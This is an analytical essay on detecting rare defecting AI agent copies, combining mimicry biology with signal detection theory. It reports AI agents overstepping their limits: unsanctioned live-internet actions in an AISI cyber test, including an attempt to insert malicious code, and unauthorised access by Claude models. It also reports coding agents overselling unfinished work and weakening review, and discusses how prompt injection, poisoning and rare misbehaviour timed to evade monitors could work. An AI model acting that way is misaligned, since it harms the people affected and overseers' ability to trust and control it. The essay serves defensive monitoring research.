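# Detecting a rare defecting AI agent among many identical cooperative copies

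## What is a defecting copy, and why compare it with a mimic?

A defecting copy is a running instance of an AI model that acts against its operator or teammates while other instances of the same model, working beside it, cooperate. All the instances run from the same file, so a harmful one can look almost exactly like a harmless one. Biologists have studied a similar problem in mimicry. In 1862 the English naturalist Henry Walter Bates described harmless Amazonian butterflies that resembled distasteful species so closely that he could tell them apart only by examining them after capture. The theory that grew out of his work covers how common mimics can become, how mistakes affect the animal that has to identify them, and what that animal can perceive.

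Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of one model at once. Some write software, some answer customers, and some check the work of other copies. One of the 10,000 is an impostor, either a genuine copy that has turned against the company or an outsider that has taken a copy's place. The company does not know which copy is the impostor, and in practice it would not know that there was exactly one. The detector is the teammate, separate monitoring program or person that has to find the impostor.

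### How identical copies come to differ

A language model is, for practical purposes, its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. They can be copied exactly, like any other file, so all 10,000 copies begin with the same knowledge, skills and dispositions. The copies can still behave differently because they work in different circumstances. Each has its own context, the text in front of it at a given moment, which includes its instructions, the conversation so far and whatever else it has read. Some copies keep notes from earlier sessions, and some have tools that others lack, such as access to a payment system. Copies also differ by chance, because the model computes how probable each possible next word is and the software then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two copies with identical contexts can therefore write different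 sentences, and over a task of several thousand steps a small early difference can grow into a large one.

A genuine copy can start defecting because of something it reads. An attacker may plant text in a web page or code file that the copy will open while working. Security specialists call this prompt injection, which AISI's *Incident Report*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in August 2026, describes as "hidden instructions designed to manipulate AI coding assistants". A badly written prompt or an impossible assignment can also make a copy defect without an attacker. The defecting copy still has the same weights as the cooperative copies, and it would probably cooperate again if given a clean context.

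Somebody can also alter a copy by rewriting its standing instructions or by loading modified weights on one of the company's servers. Wiping the conversation does not undo either change. A copy with modified weights is, strictly speaking, no longer the same model, but it started as a genuine copy and still has a genuine copy's place and permissions. Attackers can also change the weights earlier through data poisoning, which means planting harmful examples in the material a model learns from. In October 2025, AISI reported from joint work with the developer Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute that such attacks may be easier than people had believed. But poisoning changes the weights before they are copied, so it would alter all 10,000 of the company's copies rather than just one.

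A spoofed agent is an outsider that claims to be one of the copies. It might be a different model, a simple script or a person. Credentials, the cryptographic proofs of identity that agents can carry, defend against this case but do little about the others, because a turned copy's credentials are valid. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, makes the same distinction from experience designing identity systems for companies, arguing that establishing who an agent is does not establish that anyone authorised what it is doing now. The article is an opinion piece, but the distinction is logical and does not depend on data.

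In the remaining case, all 10,000 copies have the same slight tendency to misbehave in certain situations, and circumstance or chance determines which ones do on a given day.

### A rare agent or a rare act

If all the copies share a slight tendency to do harm, harmful acts can be rare even though no copy differs from the rest. Suppose each of 10,000 copies has a one in 10,000 chance of doing something harmful on any day. The company should then expect about one harmful act a day, the same number as if one defecting copy did one harmful thing daily and the other 9,999 were entirely safe. After one day, the logs can look identical in the two situations. After ten days, the lone defector has committed ten harmful acts, whereas the shared tendency has produced about ten acts by ten different copies (if the copies act independently, the chance that any two of the ten acts come from the same copy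 is below 1%). Shutting down the lone defector would end the harm, but shutting down a copy that acted on the shared tendency would achieve nothing, because its replacement has the same weights and the same chance of doing harm. The company would instead have to change the model or its working conditions, or check every copy's acts as they happen.

The best-documented illustration is a test series that AISI ran in July 2026. The institute set AI agents a cybersecurity challenge, retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and ran it 122 times with seven models. To measure the most that the models could do, it deliberately left the internet open and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 distinct actions and found no evidence of resulting harm.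 The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project, which a human maintainer refused. AISI's report gives the number of runs and actions for each of the two models involved. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that nine of the 43 runs with its own model, Mythos 5, contained unsanctioned actions. The runs with the five models not involved contained none.

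| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 (8%) | 19 |

The nine Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions used the same model as the 34 without. AISI reported no tampering and no outsider posing as the model. The more natural reading is that one model has a tendency that showed in about a fifth of its runs under these conditions, not that nine bad agents had slipped in among 34 good ones. Later work supports this. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation and saw the model attack frequently, even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5,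 but they found similar results in models from other developers.

However, the counts are an imperfect measure of the tendency. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe wrongly that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. Those runs are closer to the case of a copy turned by its inputs, although AISI notes that some agents behaved the same way with the correct instructions. The runs were also not independent, because later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left in public. A real incident can thus belong to two cases at once. The 8% figure does not carry over to ordinary use, where the filters are on, and AISI does not offer it as an estimate of anything beyond this series.

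### Mimics and what they imitate

Mimicry involves three roles. The mimic is the impostor. The imitated type is whatever the mimic resembles (biologists call this the "model", which would be confusing next to AI models). The animal that has to tell the two apart, which biologists call the dupe or receiver, corresponds to the detector.

In Batesian mimicry, a harmless animal resembles a harmful one. A hoverfly has the yellow and black bands of a wasp but no sting, and birds that have learned to avoid wasps leave it alone. *The false cleanerfish relies on aggressive mimicry to bite fish fins* defines aggressive mimicry as close imitation, by a predator or parasite, of something that a third organism finds attractive or harmless, which gives the mimic better access to prey. The false cleanerfish looks like the bluestreak cleaner wrasse, which eats parasites off the skin of other fish. Those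 fish let the false cleanerfish approach, or even invite it to clean them, and it bites pieces out of their fins. Brood parasites such as cuckoos also pass for something harmless, but for longer. A cuckoo lays an egg that resembles the host's own, and the host raises the chick.

The impostors in a deployment are harmful agents that pass for harmless ones, so aggressive mimicry and brood parasitism are the closer comparisons. A spoofed agent is much like the false cleanerfish, an outsider of another kind that imitates a trusted helper to get near those who rely on it. If the agent joins a team and exploits the team's data and labour for weeks, it is more like a cuckoo chick. Turned and altered copies also look harmless to the detector, although they acquired that appearance differently.

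Batesian mimicry fits none of the four cases, but it is worth knowing because biologists have studied it more than any other kind of mimicry. Anyone who applies its results to AI agents needs to reverse which mistake is worse. A bird that mistakes a hoverfly for a wasp misses a meal, but a bird that mistakes a wasp for a hoverfly gets stung, so the worse mistake is to treat the imitated type as a mimic. For the company with 10,000 copies, the worse mistake is usually to treat the impostor as one of the cooperative copies.

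If all the copies share a tendency to defect in some circumstances, none of them is a mimic, because there is no second type. The false cleanerfish is a partial parallel, since its harmful behavior also depends on circumstances. On a reef in Okinawa, it feeds mainly on tubeworms and bites other fish's fins when such food is scarce. But the fish is a mimic whether or not it bites, while a copy with a shared tendency is the same type as the other copies.

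### A resemblance that nobody had to evolve

The comparison is weakest in explaining where the resemblance comes from. Two animals can look alike because one mimics the other, because they inherited their looks from a common ancestor, or because the same habitat shaped them both. In *Evidence for aggressive mimicry in an adult brood parasitic bird*, Feeney, Troscianko and colleagues (2015) tried to separate these explanations for the cuckoo finch, an African bird that lays its eggs in other birds' nests. Using museum skins and an estimate of what birds can see, they compared the female's plumage with that of her closest relatives and that of the harmless weavers that live in the same grassland. Her colour and pattern were closer to the weavers', which mimicry could explain but common descent could not.

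A defecting copy would fail this test, because common descent fully explains its resemblance to the others. Its developers built them all identical. A mimic's disguise usually has some flaw that a more discerning observer could find, but a defecting copy's weights have no such flaw, so the detector has to examine its context and conduct. A spoofed agent would pass the test, and its disguise may well have flaws like a mimic's.

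Automimicry is a closer biological match for a genuine copy that defects. Some members of a poisonous species carry little or no poison and benefit from the reputation of the rest. According to *Diversity in warning coloration*, this seems to happen mainly in species that take their toxins from their food. Monarch caterpillars, for example, feed on milkweeds of varying toxicity, and the adults keep whatever poison they took in. The butterflies share a species and a pattern but differ in toxicity because of what they ate, much as copies of a model can behave differently because of their context. Automimicry also harms the poisonous members, since predators attack a warning pattern more readily when it is less reliable. But a bird that eats a monarch without poison gets a safe meal, whereas a defecting copy is bad for everyone who trusts it, so the parallel doesn't extend to who gets hurt.

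The comparison holds despite these differences because the core of mimicry theory does not depend on evolution. *How Signaling Games Explain Mimicry at Many Levels* (Casey, Massey and Mishra, 2020) describes mimicry "in natural and artificial worlds" as a signalling game. Chance assigns the sender a type, such as toxic or edible, and the sender shows a signal. The receiver sees the signal but not the type, and has to choose an action. Each side's payoff depends on both the type and the action. In the paper's version, the predator gains from eating edible prey, loses from eating toxic prey, and loses a little by walking away from either. Its best action is the one with the highest average payoff, weighted by how probable each type is given the signal. The description still holds if the predator is a monitoring program and the prey are 10,000 agents. The paper's simulations concern predators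 and prey, so their numbers do not apply to agents.

### Rarity, cost and perception

Detection depends on three quantities in that weighted average. The first is the proportion of agents that are impostors. The second is the harm each kind of mistake does to the detector, together with the effort a closer look would take. The third is which differences between agents the detector can perceive. Together they determine the best threshold, the strength of evidence above which the detector should reject an agent.

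*Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms* states the general rule that deceptive mimicry works less well as mimics become more common relative to what they imitate. Receivers that often encounter impostors stop trusting the signal. By this rule, deception should work very well for a single impostor among 10,000 copies.

Closer inspection has a downside even when it leads to the right decision. A predator often cannot tell a cheat from a poisonous groupmate by sight. *Intragroup and intragenomic conflict over chemical defense against predators* describes the "sampling cost" that the predator therefore bears, which may mean biting something that turns out to be toxic. A company can likewise read a copy's full record, or stop the copy and question it, but each check uses resources.

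*Aggressive mimicry in a coral reef fish* argues that any analysis of mimicry should centre on the receiver's senses, because a mimic succeeds when the receiver can't notice the difference, even if a human with a measuring instrument would find it large. Detectors of AI agents also differ in what they can observe. A teammate may see only a copy's messages, while a program may log every command the copy issues.

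The cuckoo finch illustrates all three. Its main host in southern Zambia is the tawny-flanked prinia, a small songbird. The mimic is rare. In bird surveys of southern Africa, observers reported cuckoo finches 1.3% of the time and the various weavers 13.6% to 32.4%. Feeney and colleagues placed preserved specimens of different birds a metre and a half from prinia nests. The prinias gave as many alarm calls at a harmless female weaver as at a female cuckoo finch and mobbed both for about as long, so they evidently could not distinguish them. They were much calmer towards males of either species.

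In another experiment, with 51 pairs, the researchers showed each pair one specimen and then swapped one of the pair's eggs for a prinia egg from another nest. Roughly 60% of the pairs threw out an egg after seeing a female of either species, compared with 39% after seeing a male weaver. In two of the 16 trials with a harmless female weaver, the prinias threw out one of their own eggs.

So the disguise fooled the birds but did not help the mimic, at least near the nest. About 19% of nests at this site suffer a parasitism attempt each year, and the researchers think this makes hosts better off treating every lookalike as a threat, even if they occasionally lose an egg as a result. Where parasites are scarcer, they would expect hosts to be less wary and the disguise to help the mimic, but they did not test a second site.

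### Hits, misses, false alarms and the base rate

In standard terms, a detector scores a hit when it flags an impostor and a miss when it lets one pass. Flagging a cooperative agent is a false alarm, like a prinia mobbing a harmless weaver or throwing out its own egg. The hit rate is the share of impostors that the detector flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of cooperative agents that it flags. Judging a detector requires both rates. The prinias mobbed the cuckoo finch vigorously, but they mobbed the weaver just as hard, so their mobbing alone doesn't show that they could tell the two apart.

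The base rate is the share of impostors among the agents being judged. In the example it is one in 10,000, or 0.01%. Plain accuracy is useless as a measure at that base rate, because a detector that never flags anything is right about 9,999 agents out of 10,000 but has a hit rate of zero.

The base rate is hard to determine outside invented examples, partly because it depends on what one counts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions on which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, a rate of about one in 47,000. It found the fourth in a batch that this scan had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds,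 and a first pass for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million for closer reading. That reading found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious, a rate of about one in 120 million. Most of the added transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so they increased the total without adding many chances for such an incident to happen.

These are also rates per transcript, just as AISI's 10 in 122 is a rate per run. That is the right unit for a tendency all the copies share, because either none or all of them are defecting, depending on how one defines "defecting". For an agent that has been turned, altered or spoofed, the company needs the rate per agent, which it can't get from a count of bad runs.

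## How does rarity change the best detection rule?

A detector needs a rule for deciding, from the evidence about an agent, whether to reject it. Signal detection theory gives the rule that does the least harm on average, but finding that rule requires knowing the base rate, the harm from each kind of mistake and how the evidence varies. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* uses airport baggage screeners as an example. They have reason to react to weak evidence, because a miss can put a bomb on a plane while a false alarm only delays a passenger. But almost no bags contain bombs, which is a reason to ignore weak evidence. Screeners can use the theory to weigh these reasons against each other.

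### The threshold formula

Suppose the detector has examined an agent and puts the probability that it is an impostor at q. If the detector rejects the agent, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − q, at an average cost of (1 − q) × the cost of a false alarm. If it leaves the agent alone, the average cost is q × the cost of a miss. Rejection is cheaper when

q / (1 − q) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

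The left side is the odds that the agent is an impostor. By Bayes' rule, these odds equal the odds before the detector looked (impostor share / cooperative share) multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is from an impostor than from a cooperative agent. Moving the earlier odds to the right side gives the rule: reject the agent when

likelihood ratio > (cooperative share / impostor share) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

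The cost of a miss is how much worse off the company is after missing an impostor than after catching it. The cost of a false alarm is how much worse off the company is after rejecting a cooperative copy than after leaving it alone.

With one impostor among 10,000 copies, the first factor is 9,999. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the detector should reject an agent only on evidence about 10,000 times more probable from an impostor than from a cooperative copy. If a miss is 1,000 times worse than a false alarm, a likelihood ratio of 10 is enough. An agent at that threshold has only about a one in 1,000 chance of being the impostor, yet the company is right to reject it. That makes sense only if rejection is mild, such as pausing the copy while a person reads its log. If rejection means throwing away a week of work, a false alarm does more harm and the threshold rises.

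### A good test and a rare impostor

Suppose a test flags 99% of impostors and 1% of cooperative copies. If the company tests all 10,000 copies, it will almost certainly flag the impostor, along with about 100 cooperative copies. Each flagged copy then has about a 1% chance of being the impostor. A flag from this test has a likelihood ratio of 99, far below the 9,999 that the formula requires when the two mistakes are equally bad.

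A test that produces a score is more useful than one that gives only a yes or no, because the company can choose how high a score must be before it acts. In the standard version of the theory, the scores of cooperative agents follow a bell curve (a normal distribution), and impostors' scores follow a curve of the same width with a higher average. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called d' ("d prime"). At d' = 0, the scores do not help tell the two groups apart. At d' = 2, the average impostor scores higher than about 98% of cooperative agents. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more impostors, and it leaves d' unchanged.

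Landy derives where the best threshold lies. Measured in standard deviations above the cooperative average, it is

d'/2 + (natural logarithm of the required likelihood ratio) / d'

When the required ratio is 1, its logarithm is zero and the threshold is halfway between the two averages. The threshold rises when defectors are rarer and falls when missing one would do more harm. The results below are for the 10,000 copies and a test with d' = 2.

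| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best threshold, in standard deviations | Hit rate | False alarms per 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 0.016% | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 10% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 44% | 157 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 84% | 1,587 |

If a miss is only as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is so high that the company would catch the impostor about once in 6,400 attempts, which is practically the same as not using the test. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold catches the impostor 44% of the time and flags about 157 innocent copies. The expected loss is then equivalent to about 717 false alarms, compared with 1,000 for doing nothing, so even the best threshold removes less than a third of the loss.

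A better test helps much more. The test with 99% hits and 1% false alarms has a d' of about 4.65, if its underlying scores follow the two bell curves. With equal costs, the company should raise its threshold to 4.3 standard deviations. The test would then catch the impostor 64% of the time and produce about one false alarm in every 12 sweeps of the 10,000 copies.

Thresholds this high depend heavily on the shape of the curves. At 5.6 standard deviations, a bell curve implies about one false alarm per 100 million cooperative agents, a rate no company could confirm from a few thousand examples. Landy mentions the Laplace distribution, which produces extreme values more often, as a possible model of the noise in human judgements. If scores followed that distribution with d' = 2, no score could have a likelihood ratio above 17, and if both kinds of error were equally bad, the company should never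 reject an agent. Cooperative copies sometimes get strange but legitimate assignments, so their suspicion scores may well be extreme more often than a bell curve predicts.

Monitors in use seem to operate at high thresholds. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported on OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents, which covered tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's work) in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, fewer than one in 10,000 trajectories, and many of those came from staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest alert level. The false alarm rate at the moderate level must therefore be very low. The hit rate is harder to judge because, although OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees independently reported, nobody can count the cases that both missed.

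### Accumulating evidence

The table assumes one observation of each agent, but a company can observe a copy through thousands of actions. Combining these observations is easiest in log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. The log odds are zero for even odds and about −9.2 for odds of one to 9,999. Multiplying the odds by a likelihood ratio becomes adding the ratio's logarithm, so the detector can keep a running total for each agent.

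In the bell-curve model, an observation with score x adds d' × x − d'²/2 to the total. An impostor's average score is d', so each observation adds d'²/2 on average. A test with d' = 1 is too weak to be useful with a single observation, but each observation of an impostor adds 0.5 on average, so the total rises from −9.2 to zero after about 18 observations. Each observation of a cooperative copy subtracts 0.5 on average, so its total falls to about −18 after the same number of observations.

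These figures are averages, and individual results vary. After 18 observations, only about half of impostors would have passed even odds. After 52, about 99% would have, and the company would get a false alarm in only about one of every 200 sweeps. Making the impostor 100 times rarer lowers the starting point by 4.6, which takes only about nine more observations to make up.

The calculation has three important assumptions. The first is that each of the impostor's actions provides a little evidence against it. If the impostor instead misbehaves in a tenth of its actions and otherwise acts exactly like a cooperative copy, its average score rises by only 0.1 rather than 1. Evidence grows with the square of that rise, so a detector that simply adds up scores needs 100 times as many observations, about 1,840. A detector designed for this pattern can give extra weight to the occasional high score,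 but it still needs about 1,270. If the impostor misbehaves in one action out of 100, the best detector needs more than 100,000 observations, and an impostor that anticipated monitoring might choose to misbehave that rarely.

These figures also depend on each bad act being hard to recognise. If a bad act stands out with d' = 5 and the impostor misbehaves in a tenth of its actions, one bad act is typically enough to reach even odds, and it takes only about ten actions to see one. When an impostor rarely misbehaves, making each bad act easier to recognise is therefore far more effective than collecting more observations of the same quality.

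Another assumption is that the observations are independent. A cooperative copy with an unusual assignment may look suspicious all day for the same innocent reason. If each agent's scores have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, they can't provide more evidence than ten independent scores, however many the company collects. With d' = 1, ten independent scores add 5 to an impostor's log odds on average, which leaves it well short of even odds. The company would need a different kind of evidence, such as a test of the copy on a new task.

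Finally, the agent has to remain the same type. If a malicious web page made a copy start defecting an hour ago, its earlier weeks of good behaviour lower its total and delay detection, so the detector should give less weight to old observations. If all the copies share a slight tendency to defect, there is no single impostor to find with a running total.

### Reeve's acceptance thresholds

Animals face the same trade-off when they decide whom to admit to a nest, mate with or feed. In 1989 the biologist H. Kern Reeve published models of the "acceptance threshold", which is how dissimilar another individual can be before an animal should reject it. The best threshold depends on how often the animal meets desirable and undesirable individuals, what it gains or loses by accepting each, and how those gains and losses combine (Scharf, Suarez and colleagues, 2020, *The evolution of conspecific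 acceptance threshold models*).

Reeve distinguished six situations. In the simplest, a guard judges whoever arrives, as when a honeybee at the hive entrance decides whether another bee is a nestmate. One version of the guard model allows for feedback from how common each type is, and another deals with robbers that compete for a resource. In the two search models, an animal either looks for one mate and settles or searches for mates repeatedly. The last model covers intruders whose harm does not simply add up, such as cannibals or usurpers. A monitoring program that judges each of 10,000 agents while the agent works is closest to a guard.

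Scharf and colleagues examined 361 papers that cited the models. Most used them as background or to explain results afterwards, and only 45 derived a prediction from them. Of these, 79.5% found what they had predicted, 11.4% found part of it and 9.1% found something else. In a typical success, honeybees admitted more nestmates and more outsiders when nectar was plentiful, because a robbery then did the colony less harm. In another, colonies of a small marine animal, *Hydractinia*, became less willing to fuse with neighbours when they were less likely to meet relatives.

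That evidence supports the direction of the effect well, but it doesn't test the exact formula. The review is not a formal meta-analysis, Reeve is one of its four authors, and a paper may be easier to publish when its prediction works. In 43.2% of the studies that made predictions, the cues changed as well as the threshold, which makes it harder to say that the animals had become stricter or more lenient. Under the theory, a stricter guard should make fewer mistaken acceptances and more mistaken rejections. In one study that didn't fit this pattern, paper wasps whose nests contained a parasitic wasp made more of both mistakes, as if they had become worse at telling nestmates from strangers. The reviewers suggest that the parasite may manipulate its hosts' recognition. In the theory's terms, the parasite would have reduced d', which no change of threshold can compensate for.

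### Thirty years of declining cuckoos

The best field evidence on rarity comes from Wicken Fen, a wetland in Cambridgeshire where biologists have studied reed warblers, a host of the common cuckoo, since 1985. If a pair fails to detect a cuckoo's egg, the chick usually throws out the warblers' own young, and the pair loses its whole brood. False alarms also do harm. The biologist Nicholas Davies points out in *Neighborhood watch and more* (2016) that most reed warblers have only one or two summers in which to breed, and a pair may mistake its own egg for a cuckoo's and destroy it or desert the nest. Mobbing, in which the birds harass a cuckoo near the nest, carries a different risk, because cuckoos look like hawks and a warbler may attack a hawk by mistake.

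In *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism*, Lindholm (1999) calculated when a pair of reed warblers gains by rejecting suspicious eggs. Her model assumes a clutch of four eggs. A pair that rejects one of its own eggs by mistake loses one egg. Rejecting a cuckoo egg saves 2.7 eggs on average, because the cuckoo has usually removed one and the warblers break another 0.3 while rejecting it. The pair recognises a well-disguised cuckoo egg 19% of the time. When cuckoos parasitise 1% of nests, the pair gains from rejection only if it wrongly rejects one of its own eggs in fewer than about 0.5% of unparasitised nests.

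Her result is the threshold formula in another form. The ratio of hits to false alarms has to exceed (99 / 1) × (1 / 2.7), which is about 37, and 19% divided by 37 is 0.5%. When cuckoos parasitise 24% of nests, the required ratio is only about 1.2, and the same pair can accept false alarms in up to 16% of unparasitised nests. So the theory predicts that reed warblers will become much more tolerant as cuckoos become rarer.

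Reed warblers at Wicken Fen lowered their defences as cuckoos became rarer. *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses to Track Three Decades of Cuckoo Decline* (Thorogood and Davies, 2013) reports that parasitism fell from 24% of nests in 1985 to 1% in 2012. To measure the warblers' defences, researchers placed stuffed or wooden cuckoos at nests and added painted model eggs to clutches, some similar to the warblers' own eggs and others clearly different. According to the abstract, the share of pairs that mobbed the cuckoos fell from 90% to 38%, and rejection of the clearly different eggs fell from 61% to 11%. The raw counts give somewhat higher egg rejection rates but show the same decline.

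| Years | Clearly different eggs rejected | Similar eggs rejected | Similar eggs rejected after a cuckoo appeared at the nest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–86 | 31 of 42 (74%) | 1 of 25 (4%) | 9 of 23 (39%) |
| 1997 | 32 of 126 (25%) | 6 of 39 (15%) | 5 of 30 (17%) |
| 2012 | 11 of 59 (19%) | 3 of 26 (12%) | 1 of 14 (7%) |

The warblers mobbed models of jays, which rob nests, and of sparrowhawks, which eat adult birds, about as often as before, so they had not simply become less aggressive. Thorogood and Davies think the change was too fast for evolution to explain and that individual birds adjust to local conditions. Early in the study, for instance, the sight of a cuckoo made pairs much more likely to throw out an egg that resembled their own. However, the results do not match the theory perfectly. Most of the fall in egg rejection had happened by 1997, and the further fall by 2012 was too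 small to distinguish from chance. Within 1985–86, the only period with enough variation to check separately, pairs rejected more eggs when parasitism was higher, but this could also be due to chance.

Rejection could have fallen because the birds raised their threshold or because they lost the ability to recognise strange eggs. Lindholm found evidence for a higher threshold. At Llangorse Lake in Wales, where no cuckoos used the reedbed, she saw warblers peck at a model egg up to 100 times in half an hour, so they had evidently noticed it, but they often incubated it anyway. When she instead painted one of the birds' own eggs brown, the Welsh birds rejected it about as often as those at Wicken Fen did. A real egg is easier to break than a solid model. The two populations therefore seem to have had a similar d' but different thresholds.

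As with the warblers, it is reasonable for the company to investigate less when defections are rare, but a detector adapted to rarity may react slowly when defections become common. By 2012, even a cuckoo at the nest no longer made the warblers more suspicious of eggs like their own. Lindholm spent a breeding season playing cuckoo calls and displaying stuffed cuckoos at Llangorse Lake, but the birds there did not reject more eggs either.

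### Learning the base rate

The formula takes the base rate as known, but a detector has to estimate it. Getty and Krebs, in *Lagging partial preference for cryptic prey*, fed great tits two kinds of prey and changed their relative frequency without warning. The birds adjusted in the predicted direction but with a lag, and their behaviour best suited average conditions over many hours, including part of the previous day. According to Landy, people also adjust imperfectly: when one type of case is much more common, they usually move their threshold in the right direction but not far enough.

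Sherratt and O'Neill (2023), in *Signal detection models as contextual bandits*, studied people who had to learn the rule from scratch. They showed 36 volunteers a series of 50 grey circles each, some good and some bad, with the shade as an imperfect clue. Volunteers gained a point for accepting a good circle and lost a point for accepting a bad one. If they rejected a circle, their score stayed the same and they didn't learn whether it was good. Their choices were predicted poorly by a model in which they used the theoretically best threshold from the start, and better by one in which they accepted circles more often as the expected payoff rose, while still taking some chances.

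The company has a harder task than the volunteers. The volunteers found out immediately whether a circle they had accepted was good, while the company may never find out that a copy it trusted was an impostor. The volunteers also saw many bad circles, which made up 30% or 70% of the total. If one in 10,000 agents is an impostor, the company would have to examine about 30,000 agents, even with a perfect test, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

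The estimate also depends on what counts as defection. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* evaluated 8,600 real transcripts of coding agents, some from the public collection SWE-chat. It found severe overselling, such as declaring an incomplete task finished, in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions, and severe weakening of monitoring or review without permission in 1.9%. At a rate of 1.9%, with equal costs, the required likelihood ratio is about 52 rather than 9,999. However, these rates are per session and AISI's is per run, so none of them gives the share of agents that defect.

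### When more danger calls for less caution

The formula implies that a detector should become more suspicious as impostors become more common. Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017), in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, showed that the opposite can be true when the detector faces the same danger repeatedly. In their model, an animal must build up its energy reserves before it can breed. At each step it sees an uncertain sign of a predator and either feeds or flees. Feeding adds one unit to its reserves, fleeing uses one, and feeding while a predator is present is fatal.

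In this model, the best threshold for fleeing rises as danger increases. An animal that flees has to make up the lost food later, when feeding will be just as dangerous. It can flee at a weak sign if predators are rare, because it will have plenty of safe chances to eat. But when predators are common, fleeing at every weak sign means facing many more dangerous meals, so the animal does better to flee only at strong signs.

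McNamara and Trimmer (2019), in *Sequential choices using signal detection theory can reverse classical predictions*, isolated the mechanism in a simpler version without starvation. Let θ be the probability that the animal eventually gains one unit of reserves without dying. If it flees, it drops a unit and then has to gain two, which it manages with probability θ². Being one unit short of its goal, it therefore loses 1 − θ² by fleeing when there is no predator, and gains θ² by fleeing when there is one. The required likelihood ratio becomes

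(1 − p) / p × (1 − θ²) / θ²

where p is the probability of a predator at each step. More danger reduces the first factor, as in the standard theory, but it also reduces θ and so increases the second. With d' = 2 and no other causes of death, raising p from 10% to 20% cuts the first factor from 9 to 4. But θ falls from about 0.976 to 0.931, and the second factor triples, from about 0.05 to 0.15. The required ratio rises from 0.46 to 0.62, so the animal should be slightly harder to scare in the more dangerous world.

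McNamara and Trimmer call the standard formula "perfectly sound" when the payoffs of a decision are fixed. The reversal occurs because danger changes the payoffs, and it requires two conditions: avoiding danger now must mean facing more of it later, and the level of danger must last. If the danger will soon pass, the animal should wait. The standard prediction also holds if fleeing uses none of the animal's reserves. When predators are rare compared with other causes of death, more predators should make the animal more cautious, and the relationship reverses only at higher predator levels.

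Holen and Sherratt (2020) reviewed a wider group of models with repeated encounters, including models of mate search, prey choice and aggressive mimicry. They found that when undesirable encounters become more common, the best detector can become either stricter or more lenient. It becomes more lenient only if those encounters are worse than the alternatives but not harmful in themselves. For example, a predator that meets mostly poor prey may do best to eat it, because waiting for something better takes too long. If the prey is toxic, eating it is worse than eating nothing, so the best detector does not become more lenient. The feeding animal arguably meets the condition for leniency too, because it leaves no offspring whether it is eaten or never builds up enough reserves to breed.

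The animal tests do not show how common such reversals are. In the review by Scharf and colleagues, 45 papers made predictions from Reeve's models. More than three quarters of these used a single guard model, and none used the model of repeated search.

A program that monitors 10,000 copies for one impostor mostly meets the conditions for the standard formula. Rejecting one copy does not make the others more dangerous or require accepting more risk later. The harm is also absolute, since a company whose agent leaks customer data is worse off than if the agent had done nothing.

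The conditions can fail when a company must get a job done and gives it to a fresh copy each time it rejects one. If only one copy in 10,000 is an impostor, ordinary failures and delays will far outweigh the danger from the replacement, and the standard prediction should hold. But if all the copies share a strong tendency to misbehave, like Mythos 5, which misbehaved in about a fifth of its runs in AISI's test, the replacement is as risky as the copy it replaced, and each rejection adds another risky run. Unlike the hungry animal, though, the company can usually use a different model or leave the job undone. The reversal is more plausible for agents that merely do poor work. If most available copies are careless and a careless result is better than none, a company that keeps rejecting them may spend more time looking for a good one than the improvement is worth.

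## How do impostors and detectors respond to each other?

The threshold formula treats the share of impostors as fixed, but an attacker who learns that a company rarely checks its agents has more reason to attack. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, explained the difference by comparing two decisions. A person without an umbrella can decide whether to stay at home from the probability of rain alone. A driver deciding whether to speed faces police officers, who also make choices and can anticipate the driver's. Tsebelis called the mistake of treating an opponent like the weather the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy".

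### Fearon's game

*Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (Fearon, 2013) models people who pretend to belong to a group, such as teenagers who buy alcohol with a fake ID. In the game, each outsider decides whether to pose as a member, which takes more effort for some outsiders than for others. The detector then meets somebody who claims to be a member and decides whether to inspect them. An inspection never flags a genuine member as a mimic, but it misses a mimic with probability p.

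The payoffs depend on five further quantities. The detector loses d for an inspection and l for a missed mimic. The mimic gains v if it gets through, loses c if it is caught, and loses e through its effort.

| | Detector inspects | Detector does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Mimic's average payoff | pv − (1 − p)c − e | v − e |
| Detector's average payoff against a mimic | −pl − d | −l |
| Detector's payoff with a genuine member | −d | 0 |

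Let s be the share of mimics among those who claim to be members. An inspection prevents a loss only if the person is a mimic, which has probability s, and the inspection succeeds, which has probability 1 − p. It therefore saves s × (1 − p) × l on average, and it pays when

s > d / (l(1 − p))

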